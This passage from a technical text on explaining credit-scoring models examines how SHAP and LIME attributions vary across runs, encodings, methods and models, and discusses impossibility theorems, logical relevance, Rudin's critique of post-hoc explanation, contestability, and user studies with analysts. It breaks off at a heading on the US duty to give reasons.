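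But a ranking of tests depends on the models used to produce it. Suppose we judge comprehensiveness and sufficiency by whether they rank "missed payment" above "short history", a feature that neither of the last two lenders' models uses. With max(A, B), sufficiency ranks the missed payment higher and comprehensiveness gives a tie. With 60AB, comprehensiveness ranks it higher and sufficiency gives a tie. The test that came out as more reliable would depend on which kind of model was more common in the trial, and a lender with the other kind would choose the wrong test if it followed the ranking.

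## Checking how far an explanation changes between runs, methods and models

A lender can also check an explanation by computing it again and comparing the two ranked lists of factors. If the missed payment comes first in one list and the debt comes first in the other, the cause of the difference depends on what the lender changed between the two computations.

| What varies | What stays the same | What a changed list usually reveals |
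|---|---|---|
| The random draws | Model, applicant, method, settings | Sampling error |
| A setting or the encoding of a feature | Model, applicant, method | A changed question |
| The method | Model, applicant | A changed question |
| The model | Applicant, method, settings | A real difference between the models |

Sampling error can affect all four comparisons, so the lender needs to measure it first.

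### Running the same method again

To measure sampling error, the lender keeps everything fixed except the random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* introduced LEAF, a Python toolkit that includes an early measure, in 2021. LEAF takes the strongest few features from each run and, for each pair of runs, divides the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. Two lists of four features with three in common score 3/5. The average over all pairs is the "reiteration similarity". It ignores order, so two features could swap places from run to run without lowering it.

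The paper reports running LIME and Kernel SHAP 50 times on each of 100 cases from four datasets, with 10, 15, 30 and 279 features. With 10 features, SHAP gave the same list every time, because there are only 1,024 on/off combinations and the software could evaluate them all. With 15 or more, it had to sample, and its lists varied. LIME's lists varied even with 10 features, unless the model was linear or logistic. The paper concludes that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME.

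SHAP can give exactly the same explanation again only if the reference rows also stay the same. These rows are often a random sample, and another sample can change the ranking. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) computed each explanation five times, with 100 newly chosen reference rows each time. One of their datasets had 45,000 borrowers and 10 features. The software covered every on/off combination of the features, so only the reference rows differed between runs. When the model was a neural network, two runs put different features first 43% of the time. For 68% of the 9,000 borrowers in the test set, the five runs did not all agree on the top feature. The corresponding figures for two much smaller datasets were 8% for loan applicants and 11% for diabetes patients.

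The SHAP values themselves moved very little. Hwang and colleagues also measured the straight-line distance between pairs of lists, and for this network no distance exceeded their benchmark. They suggest that many features have nearly equal values. If two features get 0.051 and 0.050, a tiny change can reverse their order. A lender could therefore truthfully report that its SHAP values are stable even if the main reason given in its letters changes after each run. Using more reference rows reduced the share of pairs of runs in which the top three features differed, from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600.

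Summarising the reference data by clustering also makes the runs agree, but they can consistently give a different explanation from the one based on the full data. For a decision tree trained on the same borrowers, Hwang and colleagues compared each run with an explanation that used all 36,000 training rows. Clustering gave more stable explanations than random sampling, but their top three features differed from those of the full-data explanation in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random sampling.

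Repeating an explanation can show that a single run is unreliable. But perfect agreement between runs is not evidence that the explanation is faithful, because an unfaithful method, such as the short-history explainer, can also give the same result every time.

### Changing a setting or an encoding

LIME's kernel width and SHAP's reference data can both change the numbers for the refused applicant, even with unlimited samples. So can the encoding of a feature, such as recording age in years or in ranges. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes one person in US census data whose age was the most important feature in a prediction about income. Grouping ages into 12 ranges, without changing the model, moved age down to fifth place. Across the paper's experiments, age moved by as many as 20 places.

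In November, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) added a comparison with sampling error, which these results do not include. The study trained a random forest on 32,561 people from an older US census dataset to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Patel then kept the forest fixed and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of three, five or ten ranges, which either had equal widths or held about equal numbers of people. For each version, Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people, running Kernel SHAP three times and LIME five times. LIME's own grouping of numerical columns was turned off because it would have put age into ranges from the start.

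Patel first measured the noise floor, which is how much the attribution to age changed between runs that differed only in their seed. Each value in the table is the median change caused by the grouping divided by the noise floor, so a value above 1 means that the grouping changed the attribution more than a new seed did.

| Age ranges | SHAP, relative to noise | LIME, relative to noise | People whose predicted class changed |
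|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

SHAP's attribution to age changed by more than its noise floor in all six conditions, and LIME's did so in two. The model's predicted class changed for one to seven of the 120 people. Depending on the condition, 45% to 94% of people kept the same predicted class while their SHAP value for age changed by more than it had under almost any change of seed. Checking that a new encoding leaves the predictions intact therefore does not show that the explanations are unchanged.

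Grouping could still have had an effect where the LIME ratios are below 1. Patel measured the effect using the same seeds before and after grouping, which cancels much of the noise, but measured the noise floor using different seeds. At a ratio of 0.06, someone comparing two single runs with different seeds would be unlikely to notice the effect.

SHAP's explanations can also reasonably change more than LIME's. Patel proves that using Kernel SHAP with grouped ages is exactly equivalent to explaining the original model after changing the ages of both the person and the reference people. With three ranges of equal width, everyone under about 41 is treated as 29. SHAP then explains the prediction for a 29-year-old, so its explanation may differ. SHAP values must also add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so they have to reflect any change in that difference.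 LIME's surrogate model can account for such a change by adjusting its intercept, without changing its coefficients.

The rankings hardly changed. In every condition, the median rank correlation between the original and new orders was at least 0.979 (1 would be an identical order), and the typical person kept the same top three features. Two LIME runs on the original data agreed less than this, with a median correlation of 0.944. A median over 120 people can hide a large change for a few of them, so the high correlations don't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that age fell from first place to fifth. Under SHAP with the three equal-width ranges, age moved by at least one place for 80% of people. Patel's experiment covers only one feature, one dataset and one type of model, so a lender should check its own rankings.

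### Using another method on the same model

Data scientists often compute both SHAP and LIME for the same prediction and hope that they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Twenty-four thought that the values from different methods were not directly comparable. They instead compared the top features, their order, and whether each raised or lowered the score.

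Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The two path-dependent SHAP explanations computed earlier for the loan model can illustrate them. Those explanations differed only because a programmer had arranged the tree differently. One assigned 25 to the missed payment and 8 to the debt, the other assigned them 11.5 and 21.5, and both assigned 0 to the short history. In this example, the first four measures use the top two features, and the last two use all three.

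| Measure | What it computes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share in both lists at the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share in both lists with the same sign | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two orders | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features in the same order | 0.67 |

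Feature agreement measures the share of top features that two explanations have in common, regardless of order, so two explanations can "agree 100%" and still give different main reasons. Feature agreement can also be high by chance. In one experiment, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Two random top-five lists would have an average feature agreement of 0.71.

Krishna and colleagues applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods to models of reoffending, credit risk, news topics and photographs. They used enough samples for the explanations to stabilise, so sampling error is unlikely to account for much of the disagreement. The methods disagreed more on news than on the reoffending and credit data, and most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words of a news item. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well about which patches mattered,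 with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the gradient-based methods, which score individual pixels, disagreed strongly, with a correlation of 0.001 for one pair. Agreement also tended to be lower for a neural network than for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest this is because complex models are harder to approximate, but part of the reason may be that the methods measure different things, which coincide more often for simple models.

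In a separate online study, 14 of 25 participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of the 14 relied on personal rules, such as a favourite method, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two suggested using measures such as fidelity. The first two groups, 12 people in total, are the 86% reported in the paper's summary as using arbitrary rules or not knowing what to do. When participants chose between two conflicting explanations, they often did so because one matched their intuition better. This favours the more plausible explanation, which may not be the more faithful one.

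Agreement between methods is weak evidence too, because the methods can share an assumption. In the earlier lender example, the extra term $100A(1-C)$ is zero for every real applicant. SHAP with a clean-record reference and LIME with equal weights both give the refused applicant 85 for the missed payment, 25 for the debt and −50 for the short history. But both methods run the model on people with a missed payment and a long history, who do not exist in the lender's data. Their agreement therefore does not show whether the −50 applies to any real applicant.

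Developers can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models that lets developers control how much explanation methods disagree. Agreement may be convenient for users of such a model, but it is no longer an independent check on the explanations.

SHAP and LIME measure different things, so averaging their results or taking a vote when they disagree would mix different quantities. The lender should decide what it needs to know and use the method that measures it. If neither method does, the lender may be able to test the model directly. For example, if an applicant asks whether clearing a debt would be enough for approval, the lender can set the debt to zero and rerun the model.

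### Explaining another accurate model

Two models can make the same decision for different reasons. Earlier, a version of the loan model that used the short history in place of the missed payment gave every real applicant the same score as the original. Marginal SHAP correctly gives 21.25 to the missed payment for the original model and to the short history for the other version.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how much SHAP explanations differ between models that predict the same class. The study trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, and kept only the test cases for which all five models agreed. This left 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models. The rank correlation between their SHAP values averaged 0.676 for two tree ensembles and 0.415 for a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. In a census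 dataset, the ensemble's top features were typically marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age.

Interactions between features are a plausible cause. In the original loan model, the SHAP value of high debt depends on whether the applicant has also missed a payment, but in a linear model it is the same either way.

The size of the gap is less certain. The models agreed on the class but may have differed on the score, since scores of 45 and 95 are both refusals. The logistic regression was also slightly less accurate on average (79.2%, against 81.8% to 82.7% for the ensembles). The study used TreeSHAP for the ensembles and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression, so some of the gap may come from the method.

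Thackshanaramana regards a further experiment as the strongest evidence that the type of model is responsible. Explanations from two ensembles trained on the same data with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 for an ensemble and a logistic regression. But both ensembles were built with XGBoost, where changing the seed has no effect under the default settings. The two were probably the same model, which would make the 1.000 uninformative. The results for neural networks also complicate the conclusion, because pairs of them had an average correlation of only 0.552, not much above the 0.509 to 0.525 for models of different types.

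Retraining can change SHAP explanations even when the model type stays the same. Hwang, Lee and colleagues found that retraining generally changed the explanations more than new reference rows did on their two small datasets, of 392 and 988 people. On two datasets of about 45,000 people, new reference rows changed the explanations more.

Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations between explanations from several models that agree on a case, and not treating any single explanation as definitive if the average is below 0.5. This is sensible for someone who wants to learn about the world from a model, because a claim such as "marital status drives income" looks weak if an equally accurate model does not rely on marital status. It is less suitable for a lender explaining its own refusal, because the refusal came from one model, and a faithful explanation of that model is still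 correct if other models rely on different features. The short-history explainer would also pass this test, since it gives the same ranking for every model.

### When to withhold a ranking

A lender should deal with sampling error first, because it is the easiest to reduce. If it can use an exact method such as TreeSHAP with fixed reference data, repeated runs will match, so one is enough. Otherwise, five runs with different seeds are a reasonable start. If the reference rows are a sample, each run should draw new ones. Hwang, Lee and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions once. At that speed, five runs for each of 1,000 refused applications would take about 13 hours.

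Five runs make ten pairs, and a feature's noise floor is the median difference between the two values in a pair. If the missed payment gets 38, 36, 37, 37 and 36 points, its noise floor is 1 point. If a new encoding then moves the payment's value to about 30, sampling error is an unlikely cause, whereas a single new value of 36 could easily be noise. For a fair comparison, the lender should use different seeds before and after the change, as it did when measuring the noise floor.

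Hwang, Lee and colleagues suggest checking the ranking by counting how often each feature reaches the top three, and treating a feature as stable if it does so in at least four of the five runs. They offer this as an illustration and have not validated the threshold. Such a rule is useful for cases like that of one German loan applicant, to whom the model gave a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. Six different features reached the top three across five runs, and none did so more than three times. A lender should not send that applicant a ranking based on any one of those runs. The median applicant in the same data had three stable features, so the rule would not block most explanations.

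Five runs give only a rough check. A feature that reaches the top three half the time has a 19% chance of doing so in at least four of five runs. With 20 runs and a threshold of 16, the chance is below 1%, so the extra runs are worthwhile for borderline cases. The lender can apply the same threshold to the order of features, and state that the missed payment counted for more than the debt only if it had the larger value in at least 16 of the 20 runs.

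Before withholding a ranking, the lender should try more reference rows or more on/off combinations. If two features are still too close to rank, the lender can name both without an order. More runs will not help if the ranking depends on a setting. The lender should choose the setting that fits its question before it sees the results, and record that choice with the explanation. If several settings fit the question equally well but put different features first, the lender should withhold the ranking, even if each version is stable.

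## What can be inferred from an exact attribution

More computation can remove sampling error from an attribution, and *Verified SHAP* (2026) derives provable bounds on exact SHAP values even for neural networks. But the refused applicant can't tell from even an exact list of attributions whether clearing the debt would get the loan. Suppose the list is 35 for the missed payment, 25 for the debt and 0 for the short history, with a clean record as the reference. The original lender and the additive one (10 + 35A + 25B) both give this list and a score of 70. Clearing the debt would lower the score to 30 at the original lender, which would then approve the loan, but only to 45 at the additive one, which would still refuse it.

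### How much the list leaves open

Many other models would produce the same list. Take any model that ignores C, gives a clean record 10 and gives this applicant 70. Let $a$ be its score for someone with only the missed payment, and $b$ its score for someone with only the debt. The SHAP value of the missed payment is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(a-10)+(70-b)\bigr] = 30 + \tfrac12(a-b),$$

which is 35 whenever $a$ is 10 points higher than $b$. The debt then gets 25. Nothing in the list limits $a$ itself, and $a$ is the score the applicant would have after clearing the debt.

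| Model | Score after clearing the debt (a) | Score after removing the missed payment (b) | Decision after clearing the debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong interaction | 10 | 0 | approve |
| Original lender | 30 | 20 | approve |
| Additive lender | 45 | 35 | deny |
| Debt adds nothing to a missed payment | 70 | 60 | deny |
| Debt lowers the score of someone with a missed payment | 90 | 80 | deny |

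If neither mark ever lowers a score, the first and last rows are impossible, but $a$ could still be anywhere from 20 to 70, on either side of the cut-off.

The list does show which change would lower the score more. In every row, removing the missed payment lowers the score by 10 points more than clearing the debt does. This inference works because only two features affect the score. It fails in the earlier example $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$, where all three features get equal SHAP values although removing $X_2$ has twice the effect of removing $X_1$.

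### Attribution and causal effect

Sarpong and Commey distinguish an attribution from a causal effect, which is the change in the prediction if someone intervened on a feature. The original lender's attribution of 25 points to the debt averages two such effects, 10 points on a clean record and 40 points on a record with a missed payment. Only the 40-point effect applies to this applicant.

"Clearing the debt" can also mean more than one thing. If the lender changes the entry for debt and reruns the model, the score is 30. If the applicant spends two years paying the debt off, the missed payment may also drop off the record, which would make the score 10. Predicting the second score requires knowing how the applicant's circumstances affect one another, and neither the model nor its SHAP values contain that information.

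The applicant's real chance of repaying is also a separate question. Someone who pays off a credit card by borrowing privately from a relative changes the lender's record, but perhaps not the risk of default.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a general version of this problem for methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is local accuracy, and a method is linear, roughly, if its attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. The theorems do not cover LIME because it is not complete.

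The theorems also require a moderately rich class of possible models, roughly one in which a model can behave one way near the input and another way far from it. Neural networks easily qualify. Under these conditions, someone who infers the model's behaviour from the attribution can do no better than random guessing at tasks such as describing how the model responds to small changes, finding features it should not rely on, and advising someone how to get a better result.

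The proof requires features that can take many values, so the yes-or-no loan model only illustrates it. Suppose instead that debt is an amount $d$ and adds $g(d)$ points to the score, independently of the other features. The SHAP value of debt is $g(d)$ for the applicant minus the average of $g$ over the reference data. If the applicant owes \$20,000, $g(20{,}000) = 30$ and the average is 5, the SHAP value is $30 - 5 = 25$.

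We can change $g$ just below $20,000 so that owing slightly less raises the score instead of lowering it. If we keep $g(20{,}000)$ at 30 and adjust $g$ for much larger or smaller debts so that the average stays at 5, the SHAP value is still 25, although the advice to the applicant should now be the opposite. We can also leave $g$ alone near $20,000 and change it only for much larger or smaller debts. This can give the debt almost any SHAP value without changing how a small change in debt would affect the applicant's score.

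A test that uses only the attribution cannot distinguish these two models. If it returns "owing less would help" with probability $p$ when the value is 25, it is right with probability $p$ for one model and $1-p$ for the other. Its average accuracy across the two models is therefore 1/2 whatever $p$ is, the same as a coin toss.

This worst-case result does not show that SHAP is as bad as a coin toss for the models people actually train. In their tests, Spieker and colleagues found that attributions carried some information about the effects of changes. But inferring those effects from an attribution requires further support, such as knowledge of the model's form.

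Günther and colleagues identify one kind of support, a guarantee that the SHAP values are stable in a region around the input. If none of the three values moves by more than 5 points among similar applicants, local accuracy implies that their scores are all within 15 points of 70. Those scores are all above 40, so no change within that region would get the applicant the loan. However, SHAP values can be stable only where the model is stable, and users usually have no guarantee of that.

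An explanation can also attribute points to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for grouped attributions. For the loan, a grouped explanation could give 20 points to the missed payment, 10 to the debt and 30 to the two together. The applicant can work out from this that clearing the debt removes 40 points. These explanations can become long, because 20 features form 190 pairs.

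Running the model is often the simplest way to answer a definite question. Bilodeau and colleagues show that repeated model evaluations can outperform more complex attribution methods once the task is defined. The applicant's question takes a single run, with the debt set to 0. Checking whether the applicant would be approved with any debt between $10,000 and $20,000 takes more runs, which could miss a narrow exception unless the model's score changes gradually. Direct queries are also useful because developers can build models for which both SHAP and LIME give misleading explanations.

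### SHAP values and logical relevance

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) set out a separate objection in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. Using definitions from logic, they argue that SHAP can give credit to features that could not have changed a prediction and none to the feature that determined it. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. It is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a minimal sufficient set. For the loan refusal, the only such set is the missed payment and the debt, so the short history is irrelevant.

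One of their examples has two yes-or-no inputs. The output is 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is −0.5 when $x_2 = 0$ and 1.5 when $x_2 = 1$. In the case to be explained, both inputs and the output are 1. Fixing $x_1$ at 1 guarantees this output, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. SHAP averages the output over the cases that match the known inputs, and here all four input combinations are equally common.

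| What is known | Average output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

$x_1$ raises the average by 0.25 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0. The other input, which is irrelevant, adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25 and it gets all the credit. The inputs are independent here, so the marginal and conditional value functions agree, and switching between them would not change this result.

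*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) acknowledges two possible criticisms of the early examples: they might be rare, and they treat classes as numbers. The second matters because coding "approve", "refer" and "deny" as 0, 1 and 2 gives different averages from coding them as 0, 1 and 7. Létoffé and colleagues therefore include models that predict quantities, including some whose output changes continuously with the inputs. The criticism about rarity is harder to answer. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) treats the vast number of counterexamples as comprehensive evidence, but being able to construct unlimited counterexamples doesn't show how often lenders' models have this problem.

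A defender of SHAP can accept all these calculations. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) describes a Shapley value as a feature's average contribution over sets of features, and the two contributions of $x_1$ average to zero. The other input gets credit because it changes the output when $x_1 = 0$, which is true in half of the reference cases. Létoffé and colleagues call SHAP values misleading when they do not match logical relevance, so their examples show that SHAP values and logical relevance are different quantities, but not that SHAP calculates its values incorrectly.

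This reply seems right, but accepting it means giving up the common assumption that a feature with a SHAP value of 0 made no difference. Marginal SHAP guarantees that a feature the model ignores gets 0, but a feature that affected the prediction can also get 0.

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula and changing the value function:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

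A feature then gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. In their example, $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. The numbers assigned to classes no longer matter, because the function only checks whether the prediction stays the same. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva note in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* that earlier alternatives also used sufficient sets but were not Shapley values.

For the loan refusal, the corrected values differ between the original lender and the additive one. At the additive lender, a missed payment alone is enough for a refusal, so it receives the entire attribution.

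| Lender's score | SHAP values | Corrected values | Would clearing the debt get the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 20A + 10B + 30AB | 35, 25, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | yes |
| 10 + 35A + 25B | 35, 25, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | no |
| 10 + 60·max(A, B) | 30, 30, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | no |

But the corrected values are the same whether a lender needs both marks to refuse or only one, so the applicant can't, in general, use them to answer their question.

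Explaining the score instead of the decision also requires a threshold for what counts as a change. If any change counts, the missed payment and the debt each get a corrected value of 0.5 for the original lender. If only changes of more than 45 points count, the missed payment gets 1 and the debt gets 0, even though clearing the debt would lower the score by 40 points and get the applicant the loan.

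Correlated features can also lead to superfluous reasons in logical explanations. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that this can happen when only possible cases are considered. If missed payments and short histories always occur together, "high debt and a short history" is sufficient for a refusal among real applicants. The short history then counts as relevant, although the model does not use it.

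In another of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, the model uses only one feature, which equals 1 exactly when about half or more of the other features equal 1. With 11 features, a prediction can have 252 superfluous reasons as well as the correct one. They discard any reason that covers only some of the cases another reason covers. This removes all 252, but it gives no basis for choosing between the missed payment and the short history, because those two reasons cover exactly the same applicants.

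Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's feature rankings with those from nuSHAP, their software for estimating corrected values. They scored the similarity of the top five features from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the highest places. Average scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across ten tabular datasets and were about 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools, but that claim is too strong for the dataset that averaged 0.84. Low similarity is expected from methods that measure different things, and it doesn't show which ranking is more useful.

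### Does a faithful explanation have to be the model?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, and nobody would then need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and a user who cannot tell which case that is has no reason to trust the explanation in any case.

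This holds for an explanation meant to replace the model on every input. But a statement about one decision can be completely true without reproducing the model. "With the debt cleared, the score would be 30" is true of the original lender and leaves out most of the formula. An exact SHAP list is also a true statement about averages. Its weakness is closer to another of Rudin's objections, that explanations can omit too much to be useful. In Rudin's example, the pixels highlighted to explain "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on one picture of a dog.

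The 90% argument also depends on what the user can check. Someone with access to the model can easily check whether a surrogate gives the right prediction in a given case, but it is much harder to check whether the surrogate does so for the right reason.

Rudin's strongest example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to its scores, found that the formula depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A surrogate can match a model's predictions almost perfectly while using different features. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

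Rudin's alternative is to use models that people can read. Three rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. A readable model would also help the loan applicant more than an attribution, because the applicant could use the formula to calculate what the score would be after clearing the debt. Rudin reports that she has never encountered a high-stakes application that needed a black box. A readable model may still be somewhat less accurate, as were the ten rules that Liu and colleagues extracted from their ensemble.

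Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, shares Rudin's doubts about post-hoc explanations but replies that many fields can no longer use a readable model instead, because a decision tree cannot replace a large language model. Leonelli proposes using the language model to extract facts from documents and a readable probabilistic model to reason from them. This is a good reply for systems that have to read letters or medical notes, but a weak one for a lender whose data already fit in a table.

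Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, suggests that requiring full transparency before trusting AI may be too demanding, because all inductive science carries some risk of error. But Peters is discussing scientific research, where others can test a conclusion independently. The argument applies poorly to lending, because an applicant who is refused a loan usually has no independent way to test the decision.

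### Can an explanation reveal a wrong decision?

An applicant may also want to show that the refusal was a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine whether explanations can help. They assume the applicant has a correct intuition about the world, such as that a higher income lowers the risk of default, and finds that the explanation conflicts with it.

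Suppose LIME shows that a higher income raises an applicant's predicted risk. The applicant earns $30,000, and the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 40%. The model predicts a risk of 55% at an income of $29,000, 60% at $30,000 and 65% at $31,000, while the true risks are 62%, 60% and 58%. LIME has exposed an error in the model, since the predicted risk rises with income while the true risk falls. But the predicted risk for this applicant is exactly right, and a refusal is correct at all three incomes.

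Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a conflict of this kind shows only that the model is inaccurate somewhere near the applicant. Even this holds only if LIME fits the model closely and uses only altered copies from that neighbourhood. LIME's default sampling for tables does not meet the second condition. They are more pessimistic about a Shapley-based alternative, which relies heavily on predictions for cases far from the applicant and so cannot reliably detect even a nearby error. Anchors can show that the model makes a wrong decision somewhere nearby, but not that it made one about the applicant.

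Other evidence can help assess the decision itself. One kind is disagreement between models that the lender had equally good reason to choose. If 70% of them would refuse the applicant and 30% would approve, a model picked at random from the group has a 30% chance of being wrong if refusal is correct and a 70% chance if approval is correct, so the chance of error is at least 30%. Freiesleben and colleagues also suggest looking for relevant facts that the model never received and for errors in those it did. If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, correcting the entry lowers the loan score to 20, which is low enough for approval.

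To find such an error, the applicant needs to see the recorded data and test corrected values. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend giving applicants limited access to the model to do this. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a similar right to test decisions with modified inputs, which would not require disclosing how the model works. An attribution could suggest which entries to check first, but it is not safe to skip an entry because its attribution is 0. In the example with two inputs, $x_1$ has a SHAP value of 0, yet correcting $x_1$ from 1 to 0 would change the output from 1 to 1.5.

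## Giving explanations to decision-makers and rejected applicants

Even an exact attribution can fail to answer a rejected applicant's question. Developers also read explanations to check a model, and analysts read them before acting on a score. An explanation could change how much developers and analysts trust the model, how fast they work and how often they are right, and it may improve one of these without improving the others. Rejected applicants usually see only a letter, and the law largely determines its contents.

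### Studies of developers and analysts

In the wolf and husky experiment, students trusted a bad classifier much less after they saw LIME's explanations. But all the students judged the same classifier twice, with no control group, and a second look at its mistakes might have made some of them more suspicious even without LIME. The planted flaw, treating snow as evidence of a wolf, was also easier to recognise than most faults in a lender's model would be.

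Experienced users can misread the output too, including the data scientists who, in many organisations, would have to explain it to everyone else. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two tools, including the SHAP library. Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and Kaur and colleagues concluded that data scientists over-trust and misuse the tools.

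Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, measured confidence, speed and accuracy separately. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, which included loan applications, risky pregnancies and card payments. Every review showed the case's data and the model's score. Most also showed an explanation, which was a bar chart of the four largest SHAP values with automatically generated sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Each chart was produced by one of eight versions of SHAP, chosen at random. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

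The versions differ only in how they fill in the missing features. In the table, a value of 1 means no difference from reviews without an explanation, except in the clarity column, where it means no difference from the average explanation. The first three columns are odds ratios, so 1.5 for confidence means the odds of reporting a higher confidence level were 1.5 times as large. The last column is the factor by which the time for a typical review changed.

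| Missing features filled with | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 1.16 |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 1.03 |
| Random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 1.11 |
| Values from a random real case (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Values drawn separately for each column | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 1.06 |
| Values from similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 1.05 |
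| Altered copies with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 1.04 |

No version clearly improved accuracy or made the typical review faster, and filling with zeros made it 16% slower. Confidence still rose, most with the conditional version. Similarly, in the Anchors study, LIME made students more willing to predict the model's answer for one picture but no more precise.

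The experiment doesn't rule out a useful gain in accuracy. The best version had an odds ratio of 1.19, but given the standard error, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, that range means they would be right between 76% and 87% of the time with one. The evidence that confidence rises is much stronger than the evidence that accuracy stays the same.

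Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. This is plausible, but greater confidence alone does not show that participants accepted the model's mistakes. Participants were right much less often when the model's score was further from the truth. That suggests the score misled them whether or not they saw a chart, although those cases may also have been harder.

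The rise in confidence is more worrying because it was largest for explanations that often had the wrong feature at the top. To produce charts quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to imitate each version of SHAP. They regard the imitation as close, and for the version with zeros it had the same top feature as a slower Kernel SHAP calculation 90% of the time. For the two versions that raised confidence the most, the figure was only 63% (the conditional version) and 53% (the altered copies), though some of the mismatches may be near ties. The differences between versions in the table may therefore partly reflect the quality of the imitation.

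Standard test results did not predict which explanations people found clear. Filling with zeros did best on a deletion test but worst on clarity. The version that used cases with scores in a chosen range did best on an insertion test and concentrated its points in the fewest features, but people also found it confusing. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that such tests are useful for debugging but cannot replace user studies. That seems right, but it doesn't count against the tests as measures of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation can be confusing.

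The advice to prefer the versions people find clearest is harder for a lender to accept. The clearest version samples every column separately, so the model is run on many combinations of values that never occur. More importantly, the reference data determines which question the explanation answers, so choosing the data for clarity would mean choosing the question by how clear its answer looks. Changing the wording and the chart is a better way to improve clarity.

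### The US duty to give reasons

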